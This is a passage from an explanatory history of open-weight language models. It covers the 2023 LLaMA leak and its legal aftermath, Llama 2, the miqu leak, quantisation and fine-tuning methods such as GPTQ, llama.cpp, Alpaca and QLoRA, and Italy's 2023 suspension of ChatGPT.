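Meta's first known takedown requests came within days of the leak. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shared a notice in which Meta called one user's copy an unauthorised distribution of its property and a copyright infringement. Vice found that user's repository offline and reported that Delangue was warning people not to upload the weights. Around 20 March, Meta sent a formal notice that led GitHub to remove Presser's repository, which held a script for downloading the files. Presser, writing as shawwn (2023), said he had originally got LLaMA from Facebook, not 4chan.

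These notices worked against companies that hosted files or links under their own names, but not against the torrent, which no company hosted. Removing a page from GitHub made LLaMA slightly harder to find for people who hadn't heard of the torrent, but they could learn about it from news coverage. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), Meta eventually gave up because the files kept spreading and people began to contest the notices.

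A contested notice was a serious problem for Meta. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that the film studios had used against DeCSS, also protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains, so websites tend to comply without investigating. But a user who thinks the complaint is wrong can send a counter-notice, and the site can then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. To keep a contested copy offline, Meta would have had to sue and persuade a judge that it owned a copyright in LLaMA's weights.

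### Who owns a file of weights?

Henderson, a computer science professor, and Lemley, a law professor, think in most cases nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but the training software sets each of the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of AI-generated text and images, comparing a person who writes a prompt to someone who commissions a painting, because the person describes the result and the machine works out the details. Henderson and Lemley think engineers have about as little control over individual weights as prompt writers have over those details, and possibly less.

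They also argue that weights are functional. Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea, but the statute excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, which closely resembles a method of operation.

Courts have protected a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, from copying since the 1980s, even though only machines can read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, and no such text exists for weights. They seem right about authorship, but a judge might still look for a way to protect a model that cost millions of dollars to train if someone copied all of it.

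A developer could instead claim that its model is a compilation of its training data. It would have to show that it selected the data creatively and that the selection survives in recognisable form in the weights. Creative selection would be hard to show for most developers, because they filter web pages automatically. The claim would also help authors who sue AI companies, because they say that the models contain copies of their books. Copyright probably does protect the short program that runs a model, but users can replace it with another.

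Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also think copyright is unlikely to protect model weights, but they found no settled precedent. Legal scholars have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law, so a developer could not easily avoid the problem by suing there.

A contract does not depend on copyright in the same way, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. An approved researcher who uploaded LLaMA would have broken Meta's licence, but someone who found the torrent on 4chan had never agreed to it. Meta could have sued the first uploader if it had identified them, but that would not have brought back the copies. The suit itself might have been difficult, because federal copyright law can override a contract that amounts to a private version of copyright, and American courts disagree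 about when it does. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying lyrics Genius did not own. The Seventh Circuit has been much more willing to enforce such terms since a 1996 case about a telephone database.

Trade-secret law can reach some people who never signed an agreement. In the United States, a company can sue someone who obtained a secret while knowing, or having good reason to know, that another person had disclosed it in breach of a duty. That might have covered the first people to repost LLaMA, since news reports plainly called it a leak. But the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep the secret, and its protection ends when the information becomes generally known. In California, the DVD industry obtained an injunction against Andrew Bunner for reposting DeCSS, but an appeals court lifted it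 in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect. A developer in Meta's position might have only days to act before it faced the same problem.

A business that builds a product on leaked weights might stop after one letter from a lawyer, even if it would probably win in court.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They called it regrettable but predictable, and said Meta should have known that the model would spread widely given so few protections.

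They also complained that LLaMA wrote a note in which a fraudster pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, a request ChatGPT refused. This was unsurprising, because Meta had released LLaMA without the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse such requests, but it supported the senators' point that Meta had done little to prepare for wider use.

The senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered giving access through an API or a controlled environment on its own machines. The letter imposed no restrictions, but critics quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* feared that it would turn Congress against open-source AI. Zuckerberg told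 his staff that Meta remained committed to open research.

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers no longer had to justify their request, and businesses could use the model too. Users filled in a short form and accepted a licence. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which kept out Meta's largest competitors, and it barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. A separate policy banned uses such as violence, fraud and harassment. Meta also published a guide for developers and chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests.

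Meta said that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for the first model, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta never described Llama 2 as a surrender after the leak, but the leak may have made the decision to release it easier. It had shown that programmers would improve Meta's model for free, and restricting access again would have been hard to defend after the first restrictions failed.

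With Llama 2, Meta stopped choosing who could use the model and relied on terms that limited what users could do with it. People who downloaded the model from Meta clicked to accept these terms, which makes a contract easier to prove, but the terms often got lost when people reshared the files. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even where misuse was obvious. They think narrow rules against harmful uses have a better chance in court than bans on building competing models.

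Most other developers did not copy Meta's approach. Chae and colleagues found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had an acceptable-use policy. Over 60% had permissive open-source licences, which leave almost no room for such rules.

### The miqu leak

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b and advertised it on 4chan. People who tried it thought its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted models. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most early tests.

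Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored with fewer bits to save memory. It also carried a watermark, which can help a company identify which customer's copy leaked but can't stop the copy from running.

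Hugging Face could have deleted the page, and one user reported it. In the discussion, titled *Ethical issue(s)*, another user replied that Mistral did not seem to care and that Hugging Face should ask the company before removing anything. Mensch also commented on the model's page, but only to suggest that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

Mistral had less to lose than Meta. It had built its reputation by publishing weights, the leaked model was old, and its newer models had not leaked. About four weeks after the leak, it launched Mistral Large, a stronger hosted model whose weights it kept private. A lawsuit would have raised the same doubts about copyright, and Mistral's use of Meta's weights as a starting point would have complicated the case. Ignoring the leak did the company little harm and pleased the programmers who were its main supporters.

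The miqu leak came from inside a company that had legitimate access to the weights, and the LLaMA leak probably began with an approved recipient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed public theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. That is consistent with both leaks, since neither involved breaking into a developer's computers, but it is reassuring only about break-ins.

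### Two readings of the LLaMA leak

Some people conclude from the 2023 LLaMA leak that gated access does not work, because Meta vetted applicants and made them accept a licence, yet the weights leaked after a week. Presser thought developers should publish their weights openly instead, while someone who agreed that gating fails but worried more about misuse would keep the weights in-house and offer an API. Another Slashdot commenter thought vetting was pointless because anyone willing to download a leaked copy would have lied on the application form.

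Others blame the way Meta controlled access. It gave complete copies of the model to many people it barely knew, and it needed every one of them to keep the files private. Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the model, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. With a thousand it is 63%, and with five thousand it is over 99%. The real probabilities are unknown, but this is why the senators were right to ask how many researchers Meta had approved. On this view, the leak has little bearing on a company that keeps its weights on its own machines.

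The second reading explains the cause of the leak better, but neither fully fits the other cases. OPT-175B was released on similar terms and apparently stayed private for ten months, so restricting access can work when few outsiders can use the model or badly want it. Mistral gave its model to only a few customers, but it still leaked because each customer was a company with employees. Counting the organisations that hold a copy will understate the risk if dozens of people at each one can access the files.

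The leak probably gave the public a model this good only a few months early. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, which performed about as well as the largest LLaMA, in May 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 in July. Both developers had seen how eagerly people took up the leaked model, so without the leak they might have released theirs later or on stricter terms. Hobbyists had spent that spring working out how to run LLaMA on computers they already owned.

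## Making the models fit home computers, 2023–2024

Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA on 2,048 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). A week after the weights leaked, a programmer in Bulgaria released software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop by storing each weight in less than a third of the usual number of bits. Researchers had already found that large models lose little accuracy when compressed this way, and by May 2023 they could fine-tune a compressed model on a single graphics card.

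### How much memory a model needs

A computer needs enough memory for the weights and for the text it is working on:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory for the context

LLaMA-7B has 6.7 billion parameters and LLaMA-65B has 65.2 billion. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so LLaMA-7B takes up 6.7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 13.4 GB. Many laptops sold in 2023 had only 8 or 16 GB of memory, and the operating system used some of that.

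The context is the text the model takes as input, including the user's prompt and the model's own output so far. For every token in the context, each layer of the network produces two lists of numbers, called the key and the value. The program saves them because it would otherwise have to recompute them for each new token. In LLaMA-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. At 2 bytes a number, the keys and values for one token take up 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte. LLaMA-65B has 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, so they take up about 2.6 megabytes per token.

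| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4.5 bits | Context of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.4 GB | 3.8 GB | 1.1 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 130.4 GB | 36.7 GB | 5.4 GB |

At 4.5 bits a weight, LLaMA-7B fits on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. LLaMA-65B needs about 42 GB, so it fits on a desktop computer with 64 GB. A short context uses only a small part of this memory, but the amount grows with every token. With LLaMA-7B's design, a context of 32,768 tokens would take 17 GB, over four times as much as the compressed weights.

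### Quantising a block of weights by hand

Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so quantisation software has to round each weight to one of a few permitted values. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for 8 bits, which works the same way for 4.

For example, a block might contain eight weights, the largest of which is 0.70. Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −7 to 7, with one value left over. The software divides the largest weight by 7 to get a scale of 0.10. It then divides every weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. To run the model, it multiplies the stored numbers by the scale.

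| Step | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.70 | 0.04 | −0.21 | 0.27 | −0.56 | 0.33 |
| Divided by 0.10 | 1.2 | −3.8 | 7.0 | 0.4 | −2.1 | 2.7 | −5.6 | 3.3 |
| Stored number | 1 | −4 | 7 | 0 | −2 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| Restored weight | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Error | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

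The average error is about 0.024, and no error can exceed 0.05, half the scale. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel when the network adds up thousands of products.

One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block much less accurate. If the 0.70 were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0, and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. Quantisation software therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so a very large weight affects only the others in its block. The scales also take up space. A block of 32 4-bit weights with a 16-bit scale uses 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

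The first compressed copies of LLaMA were slightly larger than that. A file listing by Justine (2023), a volunteer developer, shows 7B and 65B files equivalent to about 4.2 and 41 GB, or 5 bits per weight. The early format used 32-bit scales, which the developers cut to 16 bits in May 2023.

### GPTQ and the case for four bits

Plain rounding treats each weight separately, without accounting for the effect on the model's output. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), a method published four months before the leak, rounds the weights in order and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far.

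Suppose part of a network multiplies two inputs by weights of 0.34 and adds the results, and the inputs are nearly always equal. Plain rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.10 turns both weights into 0.30. When both inputs are 1, the output drops from 0.68 to 0.60. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.30, but it adds the missing 0.04 to the second weight, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.40. The output is then 0.70, so the error is 0.02 instead of 0.08, even though the second weight is further from its original value than with plain rounding.

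This works only if the inputs tend to rise and fall together, so GPTQ needs sample text. Frantar and colleagues ran 128 passages from random web pages through the model and recorded the inputs to each layer. GPTQ tries to minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the sum of the squared differences between the layer's old and new outputs, where X is the recorded inputs, W the original weights and Ŵ the quantised ones. The software computes a matrix from X that describes how the inputs vary together, and uses its inverse to decide how much to adjust each remaining weight to compensate for each rounding error.

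An older method was similar, but it chose the best order for quantising the weights separately for each row, which took far too long for a large model. Frantar and colleagues found that the order made little difference, so they used the same one for every row and shared most of the calculations between rows. They could quantise a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one data-centre chip.

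The GPTQ paper tested the method on Meta's OPT models by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting real text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, plain rounding | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.10 | 11.39 | 14.86 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 11.61 |
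| OPT-30B | 9.56 | 10.98 | 9.63 | 10.27 |
| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 8.68 |

At four bits, plain rounding made the 175-billion-parameter model worse than the uncompressed 13-billion one, while GPTQ did almost no damage. At three bits, plain rounding broke the largest model, raising its perplexity to about 7,300. Compression generally harmed larger models less, though OPT-66B was an exception, possibly because many units in its early layers were inactive.

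The 3-bit GPTQ version of OPT-175B took up about 63 GB, plus 9 GB for a context of 2,048 tokens, so it fitted on one 80 GB chip, while the 16-bit version needed five. GPTQ had therefore made a stolen copy of OPT-175B much easier to use before LLaMA came out.

A person with a fixed amount of memory also has to choose between a large model with few bits per weight and a smaller model with more. A 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up as much space as a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) compared such pairs in more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. For a given total size, larger models with fewer bits were more accurate on four simple language tests, down to 4 bits. At 3 bits, accuracy got worse in almost every case, and the largest OPT and Pythia models did little better than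 guessing.

They also found that shrinking the blocks from 1,024 weights to 64 added only 0.24 bits per weight but helped some 4-bit models almost as much as an extra bit per weight.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's 3-bit results look worse than those of Frantar and colleagues because their method did not correct for rounding errors, whereas GPTQ does. They suggested that methods like GPTQ might eventually make fewer than 4 bits worthwhile. Compressing a model to 4 bits may still make it somewhat worse, since they showed only that a 4-bit model usually beats a more precise model with fewer parameters that takes up the same amount of memory. Both papers tested models from 2022 or earlier on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about how compression affects newer models when they do long calculations or write computer programs.

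Researchers were still trying to reduce the losses in 2025 and 2026. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of fine-tuning quantised models that improved most on earlier methods at 2 bits, where the weights are least precise. *G²PTQ* (2026) proposes another way to compensate for rounding errors and still uses GPTQ as a point of comparison. Quantising a model twice can severely reduce its quality compared with starting from 16-bit weights, according to the manual for llama.cpp's *quantize*, a popular compression tool. This was a drawback for anyone who wanted a different version of Mistral's leaked miqu model, because the leaked copy was already quantised.

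### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to use. To produce one token, the computer has to multiply by nearly all the weights, and it must first fetch them from memory. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer note that fetching a number usually takes a modern graphics processor over 100 times longer than doing arithmetic with it. The speed for a single user therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a second that the machine can read from memory:

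tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With the models of 2023, a computer had to read roughly the whole model file to generate each token. (Mixture-of-experts models require less reading because they use only a small part of their weights for each token.) A computer that can read 100 GB a second can generate at most about 7 tokens a second with LLaMA-7B at 16 bits, because the file is 13.4 GB and 100 ÷ 13.4 is about 7. At 4.5 bits, the limit rises to 26. With LLaMA-65B at 4.5 bits, the limit is 2.7 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

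The measurements in llama.cpp's manual can be used to check this formula. They cover more than 20 formats of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Multiplying a format's file size by its speed gives a rough figure for how much data the machine read each second.

| Format | Bits per weight | File size | Tokens written per second | Size × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.0 | 16.1 GB | 29 | 469 GB/s |
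| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 51 | 435 GB/s |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 4.9 GB | 72 | 354 GB/s |
| IQ1_S | 2.0 | 2.0 GB | 80 | 160 GB/s |

The formula works well down to about 8 bits. Halving the file raised the speed by 75%, close to the predicted doubling. Going from 4.9 bits to 2.0 raised the speed by only 11%, presumably because the machine spent more of its time on unpacking the weights and on work that doesn't shrink with the file. Below 4 bits, then, the main reason to compress a model is to make it fit in memory.

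Reading a prompt is much faster than writing an answer. The 16-bit version of the same model processed 923 prompt tokens a second but wrote only 29. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the computer can use each weight it fetches for many tokens.

Hosted services use the same method to serve many customers at once. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer calculate that a high-end consumer graphics card could handle about 60 to 200 requests together before fetching the weights stopped being the main limit on its speed. Someone chatting alone at home leaves most of that capacity unused, so each token costs more than it would on a busy hosted service, even when the weights are free.

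### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on 10 March 2023. Researchers normally ran language models with large collections of Python software on Nvidia's graphics processors. Gerganov's short C and C++ program needed no other software and could run on a computer's ordinary processor. His stated goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit weights.

Simon Willison, a programmer, had it working within a day. He reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that LLaMA-7B shrank to 4 GB and LLaMA-13B to just under 8 GB. He had expected to wait a few more years to run a model of GPT-3's class on his own machine. His laptop had 64 GB of memory, far more than most, but the files were small enough for cheaper laptops.

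Other people tried smaller devices over the next few days. One ran LLaMA-7B on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, a small, cheap computer, at about 10 seconds a token. Another ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds a token, and by the next day someone had reached one second a token on an older Pixel. On 12 March a programmer released Dalai, which let people install and start the model with two short commands. People were already using the compressed 4-bit version of LLaMA, but Willison (2023) wrote in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that he had not yet seen a robust comparison between it and the 16-bit version.

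The program originally loaded its weights by copying the whole file from disk into its own memory, while the operating system kept a second copy in case another program needed the file. Justine and other volunteers soon switched to memory mapping, in which the operating system makes the file on disk appear as part of the program's memory and fetches each piece when the program needs it. Justine reports that LLaMA then loaded 100 times faster and used half as much memory. The memory saving came from eliminating the second copy, so the weights still took up as much room as before. If they don't all fit in memory, the computer has to keep reading some of them from disk, and the model runs very slowly.

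Memory mapping needs the file on disk to have the same layout as the data in memory. Meta had split the larger models into several files to run on several chips, with pieces of the same table of weights in different files. Justine wrote a tool that joined the files, so the eight files of the compressed LLaMA-65B became one.

In May 2023 llama.cpp's developers announced two changes to its file format within weeks and told users to quantise their old models again. In August the project introduced a more durable format called GGUF, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the British government's register of file formats. A GGUF file contains the weights, the tokenizer and the description of the architecture, and llama.cpp supplies the code, so users could download one file and start talking to the model.

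The format also has a field for the name of the model's licence, but this field is optional in the specification for ggml, the software library behind llama.cpp. Someone converting a model can therefore leave the licence out by accident.

A graphics card's memory is much faster than a computer's main memory, but there is usually less of it. llama.cpp can split a model between them, keeping some of the network's layers on the card and the rest in main memory. Because the layers run one after another, only a small list of numbers has to pass between the two for each token. Hardware Corner's *LLaMA LLM*, a guide for hobbyists, estimates that LLaMA-65B needs about 40 GB of main memory, or 20 GB of main memory and 20 GB on a graphics card.

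Splitting a model between main memory and a graphics card gives a limited gain in speed, because the part in main memory is still slow to read. If main memory delivers 50 GB a second and the card's memory 900, reading all 36.7 GB of LLaMA-65B from main memory takes 0.73 seconds, so the computer generates about 1.4 tokens a second. With half the model on the card, reading takes 0.37 seconds for the half in main memory and 0.02 for the other half, which gives about 2.6 tokens a second. The speed less than doubles, although the card's memory is 18 times as fast as main memory. A user who wants the full benefit needs a card that can hold the whole model, or several cards that can hold it between them.

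Compression also had to handle larger models. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, came in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Compressed to just under 5 bits a weight, they take up 4.9, 43.1 and 249.1 GB, according to llama.cpp's manual. The 405-billion version was still too large for almost any home computer, and even with enough memory, a machine that reads 100 GB a second would take about two and a half seconds to generate each token.

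By August 2026, llama.cpp supported formats from 1.5 to 8 bits and processors from Apple, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Its documentation, *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++*, also lists graphics processors from Moore Threads, a Chinese company, so users do not need American chips to run the software. A user called TheBloke had put a ready-made compressed copy of the original LLaMA-65B on Hugging Face. In July 2026, TheBloke's page, *llama 65b GGUF*, still offered the model, which Meta had once tried to remove from the internet, and gave commands for downloading and starting it.

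### Teaching LLaMA to follow instructions

The leaked model, LLaMA, was hard to use because Meta had trained it to continue text. People got better results by typing "Here is a poem about pandas:" than by asking for a poem. OpenAI had solved this problem for its own models by fine-tuning them on examples of instructions and good answers, but few outsiders could afford to have people write thousands of them.

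On 13 March 2023, three days after llama.cpp appeared, a group at Stanford announced a model it had trained cheaply. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe how they took 175 instructions and answers written by people and used them as samples to prompt text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's hosted models, to write more. It produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these examples, which took three hours on eight rented data-centre chips and cost less than $100. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

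The five student authors did a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, and the judges had worked on the project and probably favored style over knowledge. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003, and it gave the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania. The experiment was better evidence that a small model could learn to write like a chatbot for $600 than that it could match a larger model's abilities.

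Stanford treated Alpaca as a research project, partly because of LLaMA's non-commercial licence and partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its outputs to build competing models. The group published its data and method but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. It soon took the public demo offline because the demo was expensive and its content filters were weak.

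Anyone with LLaMA's weights and Stanford's recipe could make their own Alpaca without waiting for Meta's answer or for Stanford to release its version. The dated notes in Willison's *80 posts tagged “llama”* show how quickly others repeated the work. On 16 March the company Replicate published instructions for making a copy of Alpaca in a few hours on rented chips. A day later it had fine-tuned LLaMA for 90 minutes on dialogue from *The Simpsons* to imitate Homer Simpson. The software company Databricks used Stanford's examples to turn GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, into something like a chatbot. By 29 March people could download GPT4All, a chatbot made from LLaMA and 800,000 examples from ChatGPT's model, as a 3.9 GB file.

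### LoRA and QLoRA

Stanford's method adjusted all of LLaMA-7B's weights, which required much more memory than running the model. During training, the software usually keeps four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its latest calculated adjustment, and two running averages that steady the adjustments. The first two take 2 bytes each and the averages take 4 bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per weight, or 780 GB for the 65 billion weights of LLaMA-65B. Dettmers and colleagues give the same figure as a minimum, which would barely fit on ten 80 GB chips.

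Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged. Much of a language model consists of matrices, or tables of weights. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a matrix W to get Wx, LoRA computes Wx + BAx. Training changes only A and B, two small matrices whose product has the same shape as W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical dimensions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, they contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. LoRA relies on the change needed for a new task being much simpler than the model.

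*LoRA* (2021) reports that its method cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Memory use fell only by a factor of three, because the chips still had to hold all 175 billion original weights.

QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues published in May 2023, shrinks those weights as well. It quantises the original model to 4 bits, leaves it fixed and trains LoRA's small matrices at 16 bits. It restores each part of the original model to 16 bits when a calculation uses it. The researchers used this method to fine-tune LLaMA-65B in less than 48 GB of memory, on a single professional graphics card.

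Four bits can represent 16 values, but most of a model's weights are close to zero, so spacing the values evenly wastes some of them. QLoRA spaces them so that each represents about the same number of weights. It also quantises the scales. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Storing most of this information in 8 bits reduces this to 0.127, which saves about 3 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model. When memory use briefly rises too high, the software moves some training data from the graphics card to main memory.

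Dettmers and colleagues tested whether these savings made the fine-tuned models worse. In their experiments, QLoRA matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning as long as they added LoRA matrices to every layer of the network. Adding them to only a few parts, as was common at the time, worked less well.

Their best model, Guanaco, took 24 hours to fine-tune on one card. On a set of chatbot questions graded by GPT-4, it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. A smaller version with 33 billion parameters reached 97.8% after less than 12 hours on a consumer card. But in head-to-head contests on the same questions, GPT-4 was far ahead of Guanaco, and Dettmers and colleagues themselves concluded that chatbot tests of this kind were not trustworthy. The memory savings are much better established than the claim that Guanaco nearly matched ChatGPT.

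QLoRA can save memory when a model is running as well as during fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues ran their smallest Guanaco model in 5 GB by restoring one part at a time to 16 bits. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that users restore the whole model before running it, so it credits QLoRA with saving memory only during fine-tuning.

LoRA also made derivative models easy to share. For LLaMA-7B, the trained matrices in the QLoRA experiments took up 26 megabytes, compared with about 5,000 for the 4-bit model. People can publish these matrices on their own as a small file, called an adapter, and anyone who has the original model can add it. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, offer a growing number of adapters. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

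### Renting chips instead of buying them

A hobbyist could fine-tune a model on rented data-centre chips, then download the result, quantise it and run it at home. Stanford rented eight chips for three hours and paid less than $100, or about $4 an hour for each chip. Buying them would have cost more than $64,000, based on Willison's March 2023 figure of over $8,000 for one suitable chip.

Touvron and colleagues estimate that training the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA from scratch took about 21 days on 2,048 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $4 an hour each would have cost about $4 million. Guanaco 65B, made from the same model, took 24 hours to train on one card. Its makers avoided almost all of the original expense by starting from the published or leaked weights.

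Renting chips also suited people who used a model only occasionally. Two or three hours a week at $4 an hour comes to about $500 a year, much less than the price of a chip that could run a large model at full speed. But renting makes the user depend on a company again. The company has the customer's payment details and can close the account, although it does not normally choose which model the customer runs or read the conversations. People who wanted to avoid that dependence could run a smaller or slower model at home.

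## National and company blocks on hosted chatbots, 2023–2025

Most people who used a chatbot in 2023 reached it through a website and never had its weights. The company running the website could block a country overnight, as OpenAI did in Italy three weeks after llama.cpp appeared. OpenAI later cut off programmers in China, and Anthropic refused to serve Chinese-owned firms wherever they operated. Meta tried to apply a geographical limit to downloadable files. Researchers have measured what happened in Italy and among scientists in countries without ChatGPT, but there is very little data on the other blocks.

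### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and the Garante saw none for the mass collection of data to train ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023). The Garante also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information, including about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although the service was for people over 13. It restated these objections in its final decision on the case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) also mentions a data breach on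 20 March involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details.

The order required OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI complied by withdrawing the service from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

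The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the conditions on which the Garante would suspend its order. OpenAI had until 30 April to publish an explanation of how it used personal data for training, addressed to everyone whose data it had collected, not only ChatGPT's users. It had to let people object to this use and ask it to correct false information about them, or to delete the information if correction was technically impossible. It had to justify training on users' chats by consent or "legitimate interest", and no longer by its contract with them. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The Garante set later deadlines for a plan to verify ages properly and for an information campaign in the Italian media.

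ChatGPT returned on 28 April, ahead of the deadline, according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023). OpenAI had added a page explaining to users and non-users how it uses personal data, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023). It had also given all European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante continued its investigation after the service returned.

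The suspension got the Garante most of what it had asked of OpenAI within four weeks, though the conditions did not expressly require OpenAI to retrain the model. The regulator could not have got the same from Meta over the leaked LLaMA, because Meta had no way to add an age check to copies on other people's laptops. In 2025 the Garante also issued an order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

### Italian programmers during the ban

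In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban as a natural experiment. They followed about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. Output here means only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day about 2.4% of the users in the main comparison published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among people who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Their total activity did not fall measurably, and the effect on releases had disappeared by the third working day.

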